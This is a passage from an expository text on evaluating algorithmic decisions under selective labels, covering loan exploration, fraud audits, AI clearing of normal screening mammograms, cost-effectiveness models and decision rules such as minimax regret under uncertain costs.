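Without such variation, an institution may have to accept a range. If a bank approves 700 of 1,000 similar applicants and 70 default, the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 7 percent, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 37 percent, if none would. If the bank assumes that rejected applicants are between one and three times as likely to default as approved ones, the range narrows to 10 to 16 percent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops estimators for bounds on an algorithm's performance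 when past decisions depended on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when a judge has information missing from the data, and needs stronger assumptions to get a single figure.

A range for each policy is not always necessary. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, introduces work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied a trial that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Suppose that without it judges jail 200 of 1,000 defendants and 150 of those released fail to return, and that with it they jail 210 of another 1,000 and 144 fail to return. Random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same number of people who would fail if released. Six fewer failures among the released therefore implies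 about six more such people among the jailed. Of the ten extra people in jail, about six would have failed to return and four would not. (With only 1,000 cases in each group, a difference of six could easily be chance.)

### When experts always agree

These methods don't work for cases that every decision-maker treats alike. If all judges jail people charged with murder, there is no lenient judge whose cases show what such defendants do when released. Statistical corrections for unrepresentative data usually assume that every case had some chance of being observed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels.

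A 2018 method uses agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. It first trains a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5 percent chance of being let through, the method assumes that the experts were right and records the outcome they predicted. A second model then learns from both the observed and the filled-in outcomes.

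De-Arteaga and colleagues tried filling in missing outcomes in records from the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the county removed the child from home within two years of the call. Filling in outcomes made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the workers consistently dropped very few kinds of call. The researchers then altered the data so that experts confidently dropped many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dropped ones, and its results on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. This second test shows how badly selective labels can mislead, but it is not evidence that real experts are right, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

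At the benefit office, every reviewer might distrust handwritten payslips and stop claims that contain them, although nearly all of these claims are valid. The method would record the claims as frauds, and the next model would learn to treat handwritten payslips as a sign of fraud. Anchoring makes this more likely, since reviewers who see the same machine's output may agree only because it influenced them all.

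In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) accept that agreement among experts can come from shared errors, and that observed outcomes alone can't show whether it does. They propose checking whether an apparent consensus comes from many experts or only a few, and whether using it would treat demographic groups differently. Neither check is conclusive, but the office could settle the question about payslips by investigating a random sample of the claims that everyone stops.

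### Paying to find out

Inconsistent human decisions reveal some outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of how job applications are screened, Cowgill (2020) argues that noisy decisions act as accidental experiments. When tired or erratic recruiters let through people they would normally reject, the firm finds out how such people perform. If the decisions aren't noisy enough, an algorithm trained on them will copy or worsen the recruiters' biases.

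A machine with a fixed threshold has no such noise, so it never accepts a case that it would normally reject. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) explains that this can leave every later policy worse than it could have been, as Kilbertus and colleagues showed in 2020. An institution can avoid this problem by giving every kind of case some chance of acceptance, and it can then learn the best policy from its data. If a lender accepts a random 5 percent of a group it would otherwise reject, it can count each outcome 20 times to represent the whole group.

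The lender loses money on some of those loans, so it has to decide how many to make in order to learn. Wei studies the simplest case, in which applicants look identical and share an unknown probability of repaying. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, so lending is profitable on average if the probability of repayment is above c.

Suppose c is 0.8 and the lender thinks it equally likely that 90 percent or 60 percent of a new group would repay. The average, 75 percent, is below c, so a lender that considered each loan separately would refuse everyone. Lending to 20 people first has an expected loss of only 1 unit. If the lender then continues only when at least 16 of them repay, it will make the right choice about 95 percent of the time, and its expected gain from the next 1,000 applicants is about 43 units.

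Wei proved that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept everyone until the estimated repayment rate falls below a cutoff, and then stop lending. Stopping is permanent because rejected applicants provide no evidence that could change the estimate. The cutoff starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate, so the lender should be more lenient early on. This policy needs no randomisation, but an unlucky start can shut out a good group for ever. In the example, that would happen to about 4 percent of groups that repay at the higher rate.

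If the lender instead cares only about its average result over an endless future, the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance, however bad the evidence, because any finite cost of learning is negligible in that average. Real lenders fall somewhere in between. Wei's model assumes that the repayment rate never changes and that each outcome is known before the next applicant arrives, but a loan may take years to repay. A lender that expects its applicants to change has a reason to keep testing even if it discounts the future.

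### Auditing paid claims

The benefit office can get information more cheaply by checking claims without changing how it decides them. When the machine works alone, it pays 9,546 claims a month, of which 40 are fraudulent. Suppose the office picks 500 of the paid claims at random, and investigators determine whether each is fraudulent, at 20 euros per claim. The audit costs 10,000 euros and finds 2.1 frauds on average. If the office can still recover the money, it saves about 4,200 euros, so the net cost of the information is about 5,800 euros.

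The probability that the audit finds nothing is:

(1 − 40/9,546)^500 ≈ 0.12

About one month in eight, then, the office would see a perfect result while losing 80,000 euros to fraud.

An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the error rate at which n cases would have only a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. After 500 clean cases the limit is 0.6 percent, or 57 frauds a month, which is more than the office has. To show that fewer than one paid claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, the office would need about 3,000 clean cases, at a cost of 60,000 euros.

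The rule also assumes that the auditors catch every fraud. If they missed 30 percent, as the office's reviewers do, the limit after 500 clean cases would rise to about 82 frauds a month.

A small audit is much better at detecting a large change. If a new kind of forgery raised the number of frauds paid from 40 to 400 a month, the office would lose an extra 720,000 euros a month. An audit of 100 claims, costing 2,000 euros, would find about four of the frauds on average and would find none only about 1 percent of the time. The office could also check claims just below the machine's threshold more often than the rest, as long as every paid claim has some chance of selection and the office weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

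### Letting chance decide

Many people would object to a court that released defendants at random to improve its data. The releases would put other people at risk without their consent, and two defendants with identical cases would receive different treatment for no reason that either could challenge.

One reply is that chance already affects who goes free. The New York study depended on defendants being assigned to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being far more lenient than others. But nobody introduced that arbitrariness to collect data, and a court that discovers it has a reason to reduce it. An official who deliberately releases someone they consider dangerous is also more clearly responsible for what follows.

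A better reply is that the institution never needs to refuse anyone at random, because refusals hide the outcome. It only needs to accept some people at random. This usually benefits them, but someone who defaults on a loan ends up with a damaged credit record.

The institution can also randomise only where the decision is close. Without a reviewer, paying a claim with a 6 percent probability of fraud costs the benefit office 26 euros more than stopping it, and the claimant gains if the claim is valid. However, this policy would not reveal confident mistakes, because they lie far from the threshold, where no decisions are randomised.

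The objection is weak for benefit fraud, because the office can randomise whom it checks without randomising its decisions. Nearly all the people it audits will be honest, so it should ask as little of them as possible and keep paying them during the audit. Courts and lenders have no equivalent check. A lender can reasonably risk some small loans, but a court deciding whether to release someone accused of serious violence may have to rely on differences in how its judges decide and accept wide uncertainty.

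## Clearing normal exams in cancer screening

Cancer screening offers some of the best data for testing expected-cost models, because screening programmes find out about many of their mistakes without randomising any decisions. If radiologists clear a mammogram that shows a tumour, the tumour usually keeps growing, and a cancer register records the diagnosis within a few years.

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, a practice known as double reading. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive. A false negative may later be found as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Not every interval cancer was missed at screening, because some tumours grow fast enough to appear after a clear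 mammogram.

More than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal exams. Programmes can use AI to reduce this work in two ways. With triage to one reader, the exams that the AI scores as low risk are read by one radiologist instead of two. With autonomous clearing, the AI classifies those exams as normal and no radiologist reads them.

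### MASAI and triage to one reader

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The AI sorted exams into single or double reading and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90 percent of exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the number of readings fell by 44.3 percent.

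There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases compared with 93. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

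An arrangement that takes fewer readings, finds a larger share of cancers and causes no more false alarms is preferable whatever the cost ratio. But the 20 percent limit implies a ratio. A rise of 20 percent would mean 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, and AI saved about 886 readings per 1,000. A programme willing to accept that rise would be accepting one additional interval cancer for about every 2,500 readings saved.

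At least one radiologist read every exam in MASAI, so the trial did not test autonomous clearing. In a news release quoted by HealthDay, Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, but she described a radiologist still reading the exams with the AI's support.

### Leaving exams unread

AITIC, a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested using AI to clear normal exams. It evaluated the mammograms of 31,301 women using two procedures in parallel. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every exam. In the other, exams the AI classified as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. The AI procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under the standard procedure.

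The trial tested detection and recall for noninferiority. Detection passed easily, at 15.2 percent higher (confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4), but recall failed because it was 14.8 percent higher (9.0 to 20.6). Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8 and 5.5 percent and reports that recall achieved noninferiority, but according to the trial's abstract, it did not.

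The AI procedure may still have the lower expected cost even though it fails that test. It would have found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 190 more women who did not have cancer, or about six for each extra cancer. Under both procedures, about 13 percent of recalls found cancer. A programme that already accepts this yield has little reason to refuse more recalls with the same yield, unless many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

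The higher detection rate came from the AI's support on the exams that radiologists did read, since clearing exams can only miss cancers that a radiologist would have found. A hospital could use that support while still having radiologists read every exam. The results for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, are easier to interpret because detection and recall stayed about the same while the AI procedure cut the workload by 65.5 percent.

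In the AITIC trial, two radiologists read every woman's exam in the usual way, even if the AI had cleared it. This protected the women and let the researchers immediately count the cancers that would have been missed by relying on the AI's clearance. But because doctors could treat those cancers promptly, we can't tell from the trial how many would have become interval cancers or how much harm the delay would have done.

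#### PRAIM's simulated clearing

A study meant to isolate the effect of clearing should compare AI support for every exam with AI support for only some. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) made that comparison possible with PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI tagged 56.7 percent of exams as normal and alerted radiologists when they passed an exam it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it.

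The researchers then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Compared with screening without AI, detection would have been 16.7 percent higher instead of 17.6 percent, and recalls would have been 15.0 percent lower instead of 2.5 percent. Clearing these exams would have lost about a twentieth of the gain in detection but avoided more than half of the readings.

Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose exams the AI had tagged normal and found 45 cancers among them. Clearing all the exams tagged normal would have missed one cancer per 5,800 exams and avoided 67 false recalls per missed cancer.

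The figure of 45 may be too low. In exams tagged normal, radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 when they worked without the AI's display and 1.3 when they used it. Chance could explain much of that difference, but anchoring could also have contributed, since radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal and 30 seconds on exams with no tag or alert. At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 61 cancers in the tagged exams.

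PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for exams tagged normal, so the researchers had to correct for the difference between the groups. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system. The simulation also replays old decisions, as CoDoC's test on British mammograms did, and assumes that radiologists would read just as well if every easy exam were removed from their lists.

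Even so, PRAIM indicates where a radiologist's time is most valuable. The AI displayed its alert for 2,233 exams that a radiologist had just passed, and the second look led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. The other reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway. In GEMINI, a Scottish study, radiologists took another look at 1,345 exams that the AI flagged after double reading had passed them. They found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 exams (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Both yields are far higher than one in 5,800.

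GEMINI compared 17 ways to use AI, all of which kept a human reader for every exam. The main approach would have found 10.4 percent more cancers and cut readings by up to 31 percent, with almost no change in recalls. A programme that doesn't trust AI to clear exams on its own can therefore still avoid much of the reading.

### How many cancers are in the lowest-scored exams

In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of the same company's AI on Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021 that two radiologists had already read. The 70 percent of exams that the AI scored lowest contained 1.8 percent of the cancers that screening had found (107 of 5,977) and 34.5 percent of the interval cancers (625 of 1,812).

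Leaving the exams unread would have caused the programme to miss the 107 cancers. It would have made no difference to the 625, because the radiologists had read those exams and not diagnosed the cancers. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, clearing 70 percent of exams would have reduced the programme's sensitivity only from 76.7 to 75.3 percent.

On average, one cancer is lost for every 6,700 exams cleared, but the number lost per additional exam rises steeply as more exams are cleared. The last column of the table gives the number of additional exams cleared for each additional cancer lost.

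| Exams cleared | Screen-detected cancers lost | Additional exams per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored 50% | 21 | 24,200 |
| Lowest-scored 70% | 107 | 2,400 |
| Lowest-scored 80% | 200 | 1,100 |
| Lowest-scored 90% | 423 | 460 |

A programme that considered only the average miss rate could easily clear too many exams. If it cleared 90 percent of them, it would miss only one cancer per 2,200 exams on average, but one per 460 in the last tenth it cleared.

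Most of the 107 cancers were hard to see, but both radiologists had rated 12 of them as at least intermediate in suspicion. Hovda and colleagues think the AI should probably have scored those higher. The invasive cancers among the 107 were fairly small, with a median diameter of 10 millimetres, compared with 13 for cancers in the 3 percent of exams that the AI rated most suspicious. Missing one of the 107 may therefore do less harm than missing an average cancer.

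Radiologists might make up for the 107 lost cancers by finding 31 percent of the 344 interval cancers among the exams with the top 3 percent of AI scores. This would not be easy, since both radiologists had rated 226 of the 344 as negative at the first reading.

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues got much worse results in an earlier study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019). They found that cutting the reading workload by 47 percent would exclude 7 percent of exams with cancer. Clearing the lowest-scored half of exams in Norway would exclude 0.4 percent of screen-detected cancers. AI has probably improved, but the comparison is rough because the 2019 study used a different system and a small collection of exams in which a quarter of the women had cancer.

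### The price of a missed cancer

Like the benefit office's threshold for stopping claims, a cut-off for clearing exams implies how heavily to weigh an error, in this case a missed cancer. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide the data to calculate that weight in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They scored 114,229 mammograms from one American institution with Mirai, the free model that a San Francisco hospital used to choose women for faster readings. For each possible cut-off, they counted the exams cleared, the cancers among them that radiologists had caught, and the false recalls avoided.

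At a cut-off of 0.05, clearing removes 41,127 exams, misses 30 of those cancers and avoids 2,444 false recalls. At 0.20, it removes 85,220 exams, misses 141 cancers and avoids 5,803 false recalls. Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 therefore saves 397 more readings and avoids about 30 more false recalls for each additional cancer missed.

The change breaks even when a missed cancer costs:

(readings saved × cost of a reading + false recalls avoided × cost of a recall) / additional cancers missed

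Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, give a cost of 2.70 euros for a reading and about 371 euros for a recall. At those costs, the higher cut-off is worthwhile only if a missed cancer costs less than about 12,300 euros. Calculated over smaller steps, this break-even cost falls as the cut-off rises.

| Change in cut-off | More exams cleared | More cancers missed | More false recalls avoided | Break-even cost of a missed cancer (euros) |
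|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 29,840 | 28 | 1,851 | 27,400 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 22,800 | 45 | 1,665 | 15,100 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 21,293 | 66 | 1,694 | 10,400 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 10,859 | 64 | 1,019 | 6,400 |

About 90 percent of each price comes from avoided recalls. Radiologists' reading time adds very little, since 397 readings at 2.70 euros each cost only about 1,070 euros. The prices leave out the anxiety of a false recall, which would raise them, but they would be lower in most of Europe, where programmes recall far fewer women than the 8.7 percent in these data.

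The Swedish model also allows a rough estimate of what a missed cancer costs. Under its assumptions, over the lifetimes of 1,000 women, screening with AI support would find about 18 cancers that would otherwise have been interval cancers. This gains 10.8 quality-adjusted life years and saves about 60,000 euros in treatment, or roughly 0.6 years and 3,300 euros per cancer. If a year of full health is worth 50,000 euros, missing one of these cancers costs about 33,000 euros. At that cost, none of the steps in the table would be worthwhile, so the cut-off should be below 0.05.

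This result may not apply to other systems. At a cut-off of 0.05, Mirai cleared 36 percent of exams but missed 4 percent of the cancers that radiologists had caught, a much worse trade-off than the Norwegian study found with another system. Bernstein and colleagues stress that they use their numbers to illustrate a method, not to recommend a cut-off or assess a product.

#### Can better reading make up for the losses?

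Bernstein and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.05 because it might cause no net increase in missed cancers. Radiologists with fewer exams to read, and a higher proportion of cancers among them, might find some cancers they would otherwise miss. At this cut-off, the exams left for radiologists include 129 cancers that they originally missed. Finding 23 percent of those would offset the 30 cancers lost by clearing exams. Bernstein and colleagues assume 30 percent for illustration.

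Nobody knows the true percentage. But at 0.20, clearing loses 141 cancers, and no improvement in reading the remaining exams could make up for that, because they include only 66 cancers that radiologists had missed.

They chose 0.20, which they call mathematically optimal, because it maximises Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The index contains no explicit costs, but maximising it minimises expected cost only if one missed cancer is as bad as about 131 unnecessary readings, because the data include about 131 healthy women for each woman with cancer. At Swedish prices, those readings cost about 350 euros. Including the false recalls they cause would raise the figure to several thousand euros, which is still low for a missed cancer.

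Bernstein and colleagues reject an expected-utility method that Fan and colleagues proposed, because the relative values it requires are hard to define and justify. Choosing 0.20 without stating a value doesn't avoid these difficulties. The aim of no net increase in missed cancers is easier to defend to patients, but applying it strictly would rule out an arrangement that missed one more cancer and spared thousands of women a false recall.

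### Economic models

A full economic evaluation follows women for the rest of their lives. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated British women invited for screening every three years from age 50. They took the AI's accuracy from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which radiologists and AI read the same exams. The table compares each strategy with reading by two radiologists.

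| Strategy | Quality-adjusted life years per woman | Cost per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | – | – | 1,545 |
| One radiologist and AI | +0.00019 | −£31 | 1,506 |
| AI alone | +0.00009 | −£160 | 1,535 |
| Two radiologists and AI | +0.00023 | +£73 | 1,491 |

AI alone had the highest net benefit, which is the value of the health gained, at £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), minus the cost. Hill and Roadevin estimated a 100 percent probability that it was the best strategy. About 99 percent of its advantage over two radiologists is money saved, because its health gain is worth only £1.80 per woman. The confidence interval for the health gain runs from −0.00077 to 0.00094 QALYs, so AI alone might instead reduce health. This uncertainty barely affects the ranking because even the loss at the lower end is valued at only about £15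 per woman.

Using AI alone instead of one radiologist with AI saves about £12.8 million per 100,000 women but results in 29 more deaths, or one for every £443,000 saved. If a year of full health is worth £20,000, keeping the radiologist is worthwhile only if preventing each death adds more than 22 such years. That is unlikely for women who join screening at 50 and might die of breast cancer much later, particularly as the model gives later years less weight. Someone who thinks £20,000 is too little for a year of a woman's life could reasonably choose to keep the radiologist.

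#### What a reading costs

The UK result depends heavily on the cost of a radiologist's reading, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11. The AI costs £5.91 per exam, including its licence, computers and supervision. In the Swedish model, a reading costs 2.70 euros, or about £2.30. At the Swedish price, two readings would cost less than the AI that replaces them, and most of the saving from AI alone would disappear.

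The Swedish figure is based on a radiologist who costs 79 euros an hour and reads 29 exams in that time. Hill and Roadevin use a salary of £113,962, which is about £90 an hour if a radiologist works the 1,260 hours a year assumed in a Norwegian study. At that rate, their figure of £25.11 would pay for nearly 17 minutes, but it also reflects locum staff, actual workloads and the settling of disagreements. These may be real expenses, but a programme would save them only if it could cut staff or give them other useful work. In a country with too few radiologists, that other work could be worth more than their pay, which would justify a high price.

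Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, measured how long radiologists in Norway spend reading screening mammograms. Half of all readings took 25 seconds or less. Even at a full minute each, the readings would take up only 9 percent of the work at the country's breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 of 70.7 full-time positions.

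Extra recalls can cancel that saving, because each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2 to 5.5 percent would take up more time than the AI saved. The break-even point is a rise of about 1.7 percentage points.

With the same allowances, AITIC's procedure would save about 76 seconds of reading per woman, but additional recalls would take up 25 seconds of that. For ordinary digital mammograms, where the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, the additional recalls would take up more than 60 percent of the time saved. The net saving could be smaller still, because cleared exams are often the ones radiologists read fastest.

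#### What the models assume about errors

The UK model assumes that AI and radiologists find cancers with the same mix of stages, and that AI finds no larger share of harmless ones. PRAIM gives some reason to doubt this, because most of the additional cancers found with AI there were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. Treating a woman for a cancer that would never have harmed her costs money and damages her health, so finding more cancers could make the result worse.

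The model also draws each screening result from an average sensitivity for the woman's age and breast density. If the AI repeatedly misses a certain kind of tumour, a woman who has one could receive a clear result in several rounds, and a model based on average rates would understate the harm. Two radiologists can also both miss the same kind of tumour, but the radiologists change from round to round, whereas the same software may read every exam in the country.

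In the Swedish model, by contrast, the overall saving of 59,320 euros per 1,000 women comes from treating cancers that screening finds earlier. Two radiologists read the 30 percent of exams with the highest scores, and one reads the rest. This saves 20,703 euros in readings over the women's lifetimes, but the AI licence costs 20,840 euros.

Lyth and colleagues assumed that every additional cancer found with AI would otherwise have become an interval cancer, which roughly halves the interval cancer rate. MASAI later measured a 12 percent reduction, with a range that included no reduction. If the benefits shrank in proportion, the AI would still be worthwhile, but the gain would fall from 10.8 quality-adjusted life years to about 2.7, and the saving would fall to about 14,000 euros.

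Neither model includes the cost of keeping radiologists available for when the AI can't be used. In GEMINI, the AI never received the images of 29 percent of the women because of a software time-out, and its exclusion rules stopped it from reading 10 percent of the exams it did receive. A programme that no longer employed enough radiologists to read these exams would have to delay the women's results.

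### Permission to leave an exam unread

Cervical screening offers a precedent from 1998, when the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap, a machine that examined smear slides, for use as a first reader. It could mark up to a quarter of the slides "no further review", and the laboratory could file those without anyone looking at them. The approval limited the share of slides rather than setting a cost for a missed lesion. Such a cap is easy to enforce, and it's cautious if the lowest-scored quarter contains as few cases as the Norwegian mammograms did. But it stays the same if the disease becomes more common or the machine gets worse. Cervical lesions also usually develop slowly, so a later smear may catch one that the machine missed.

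Some clinics in the United States and Hungary and the screening programme in Denmark's capital region already use AI to help read mammograms, according to de Vries and colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that going further and leaving some mammograms unread by radiologists would require significant changes in policy and regulation. They suggest that regulators could set the cut-off at a level where missed cancers don't increase overall, after a study of how local radiologists read the remaining exams.

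Hovda, Holen and Hofvind interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee decisions made by AI in health care. They add that the oversight procedures still need to be defined, and might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

Radiologists could oversee the system by checking a sample of cleared exams, but missed cancers are so rare that they would learn little. Norway's programme screens about 247,000 women a year. If it cleared 70 percent of exams and radiologists read a random 5 percent of those, they would expect to find about one cancer a year. The programme would have to rely mainly on its register of interval cancers, which would take years to show a problem.

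More evidence on AI in British screening should come from EDITH, an £11 million trial that will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Hill and Roadevin. Even that trial could be too small to measure the harm from clearing alone. If all the cancers lost by clearing 70 percent of Norway's exams became interval cancers, the interval cancer rate would rise by about 6 percent. With two equal groups and interval cancers as common as in MASAI, a trial of 700,000 women could measure that rise only to within about 11 percentage points either way.

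## When costs are uncertain or cannot be priced

An even larger screening trial would narrow the estimated range of harm from clearing exams. Data help less when losses are rare but large enough to dominate the average, because the records may not contain any. Data cannot settle whether an institution may trade the loss of a person's right to reasons against other losses.

### Costs known only within a range

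Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see whether its recommendation changes. At the benefit office, with claimants' losses included, having the reviewer check flagged claims remains cheaper than using the machine alone until the cost of a review rises from 20 euros to about 814, or the cost of a missed fraud rises from 2,000 euros to about 9,500. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives such break-even points for deferral from the cost of review and the expert's error rate.

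Changing one input at a time can make a recommendation look safer than it is. The check would still be cheaper if a missed fraud cost 4,000 euros, or if a wrongful stop cost the claimant only 500 euros. If both were true, the machine alone would be cheaper, at about 336,000 euros compared with 363,000 with the check.

Suppose the office knows only that a wrongful stop costs the claimant between 0 and 1,500 euros. Minimax regret is one rule for choosing without probabilities. An arrangement's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest arrangement, given the true cost of a wrongful stop. The rule picks the arrangement whose largest regret is smallest.

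| Arrangement | Regret if the claimant loses 0 (euros) | Regret if the claimant loses 1,500 (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 360,600 |
| Reviewer alone | 220,400 | 287,000 |
| Reviewer checks flagged claims | 76,000 | 0 |
| Either can flag | 144,400 | 647,600 |
| Pay every claim unchecked | 290,600 | 210,200 |

The largest regret always occurs at one end of the range here, so the table is enough to choose the check. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that planners often prefer minimising the largest regret to minimising the worst cost because regret excludes costs that the decision can't affect. If every option does badly in some disaster, a planner who looks only at the worst cost will choose whichever option is slightly less bad in that disaster, even if it is much worse the rest of the time.

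A mixture can have a lower regret still. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two options might be the better one, the rule always recommends randomising between them. If M₁ and M₂ are the largest regrets of the two options, the mixture's largest regret is:

M₁ × M₂ / (M₁ + M₂)

For the machine alone and the check, this is about 62,800 euros. To achieve it, the office would send a random 83 percent of flagged claims to the reviewer and leave the rest stopped without review. It would then have to tell some claimants that nobody had read their file because a lottery had excluded it from review.

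### When minimax regret misleads

The rule leads to bad decisions if the office uses it in place of probabilities it already has. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) applies minimax regret to an employer who can call an applicant back, not call back, or defer the decision. Suppose the benefit office applied minimax regret to each claim, counting only its own losses and ignoring the machine's scores. The largest regret would be 2,000 euros for paying, 620 for deferring and 100 for stopping, so the office would stop all 10,000 claims.

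The answer also depends heavily on the ends of the range. When the office compares only the machine alone and the check, minimax regret picks whichever is cheaper at the midpoint. If the top of the range were 500 euros instead of 1,500, it would pick the machine. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner is setting a single quantity, such as a threshold, at most two scenarios determine the answer if the costs are suitably shaped. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) has a similar result for the worst total cost. At most two sets of error costs determine the best classifier, however many the designer supplies. An office that finds probabilities too arbitrary may therefore rely on one or two equally arbitrary scenarios.

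Adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses that option. Suppose the claimant's loss lies between 0 and 600 euros. The largest regret is 76,000 euros for the check and 98,700 for the machine alone, so the office picks the check. The machine's vendor then offers a second, stricter product that misses only 15 frauds but wrongly stops 500 valid claims. If claimants lose nothing, this product costs 80,000 euros, which raises the check's largest regret to 105,400. The new product's own largest regret is about 193,000 euros, and the original machine's is still 98,700, so the office now picks the original machine.

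Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could game a regret-based rule by introducing irrelevant options. They also prove that any regret-based rule that irrelevant options never sway amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, which makes the problem hard to fix.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends minimax regret against this objection, which Chernoff raised in 1954. It points out that if the rule selects a single option, no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. That is true of the office's choice both before and after the vendor's offer, so neither choice is foolish, but the defence doesn't explain why the offer should matter. Before calculating regrets, the office can limit the problem by removing any option it would never adopt.

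### Rare losses that dominate the average

Suppose a faulty software update could make the machine stop every valid claim for a month. Each wrongful stop costs the office and the claimant 1,600 euros in total, so 9,800 of them would cost about 15.7 million euros. If the chance of such a failure is 1 percent a month, the risk adds about 157,000 euros to the average monthly cost of using the machine alone.

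The office's records could easily contain no sign of the fault. There is a 55 percent chance that five years would pass without such a month, and the fault's average recorded cost would then be zero. Sixty months without the fault would rule out only monthly probabilities above about 5 percent. At 5 percent, the fault would cost an average of 784,000 euros a month, more than all the machine's ordinary errors.

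*What You See and What You Don't See* (2020) notes that when the extreme outcomes are all losses, the average of past losses tends to be lower than the true average. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates this gap for war deaths by modelling the extremes. For conflicts above the lower size thresholds it considers, the estimated true average is almost three times the recorded one.

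The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same difficulty in climate policy. His *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007) argues that we can learn little about extreme damage from finite data. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) shows that the probability of extremes can remain high even after a careful analyst has updated on the evidence. Under some conditions the expected loss then has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem, and comparing expected costs stops making sense. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* describes those conditions as limited, but agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. The benefit office's losses can't be infinite, because it has a finite number of claimants, but it still has the problem of learning about a disaster it has never had.

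One response is to report a tail measure alongside the average. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent of months. With a 1 percent chance of the faulty update, the machine alone costs an average of about 0.7 million euros a month and has an expected shortfall of 3.6 million. The second figure would help a manager who can't survive one terrible month. But if the chance of the fault is really 0.1 percent, the expected shortfall is only about 0.85 million. A tail measure gives more weight to disasters, but the office still has to know how likely they are.

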